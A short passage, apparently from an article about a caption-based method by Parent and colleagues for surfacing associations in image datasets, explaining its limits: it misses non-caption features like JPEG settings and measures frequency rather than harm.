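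The method can find only what would appear in a caption, so it misses JPEG settings and probably a scanner's tint. Parent and colleagues also stress that it measures frequency and does not show whether an association is harmful or relevant. If rings ranked at the top for "jewellery" as smiles did for "good", the two results would look alike, and a person would have to decide which one was a problem.
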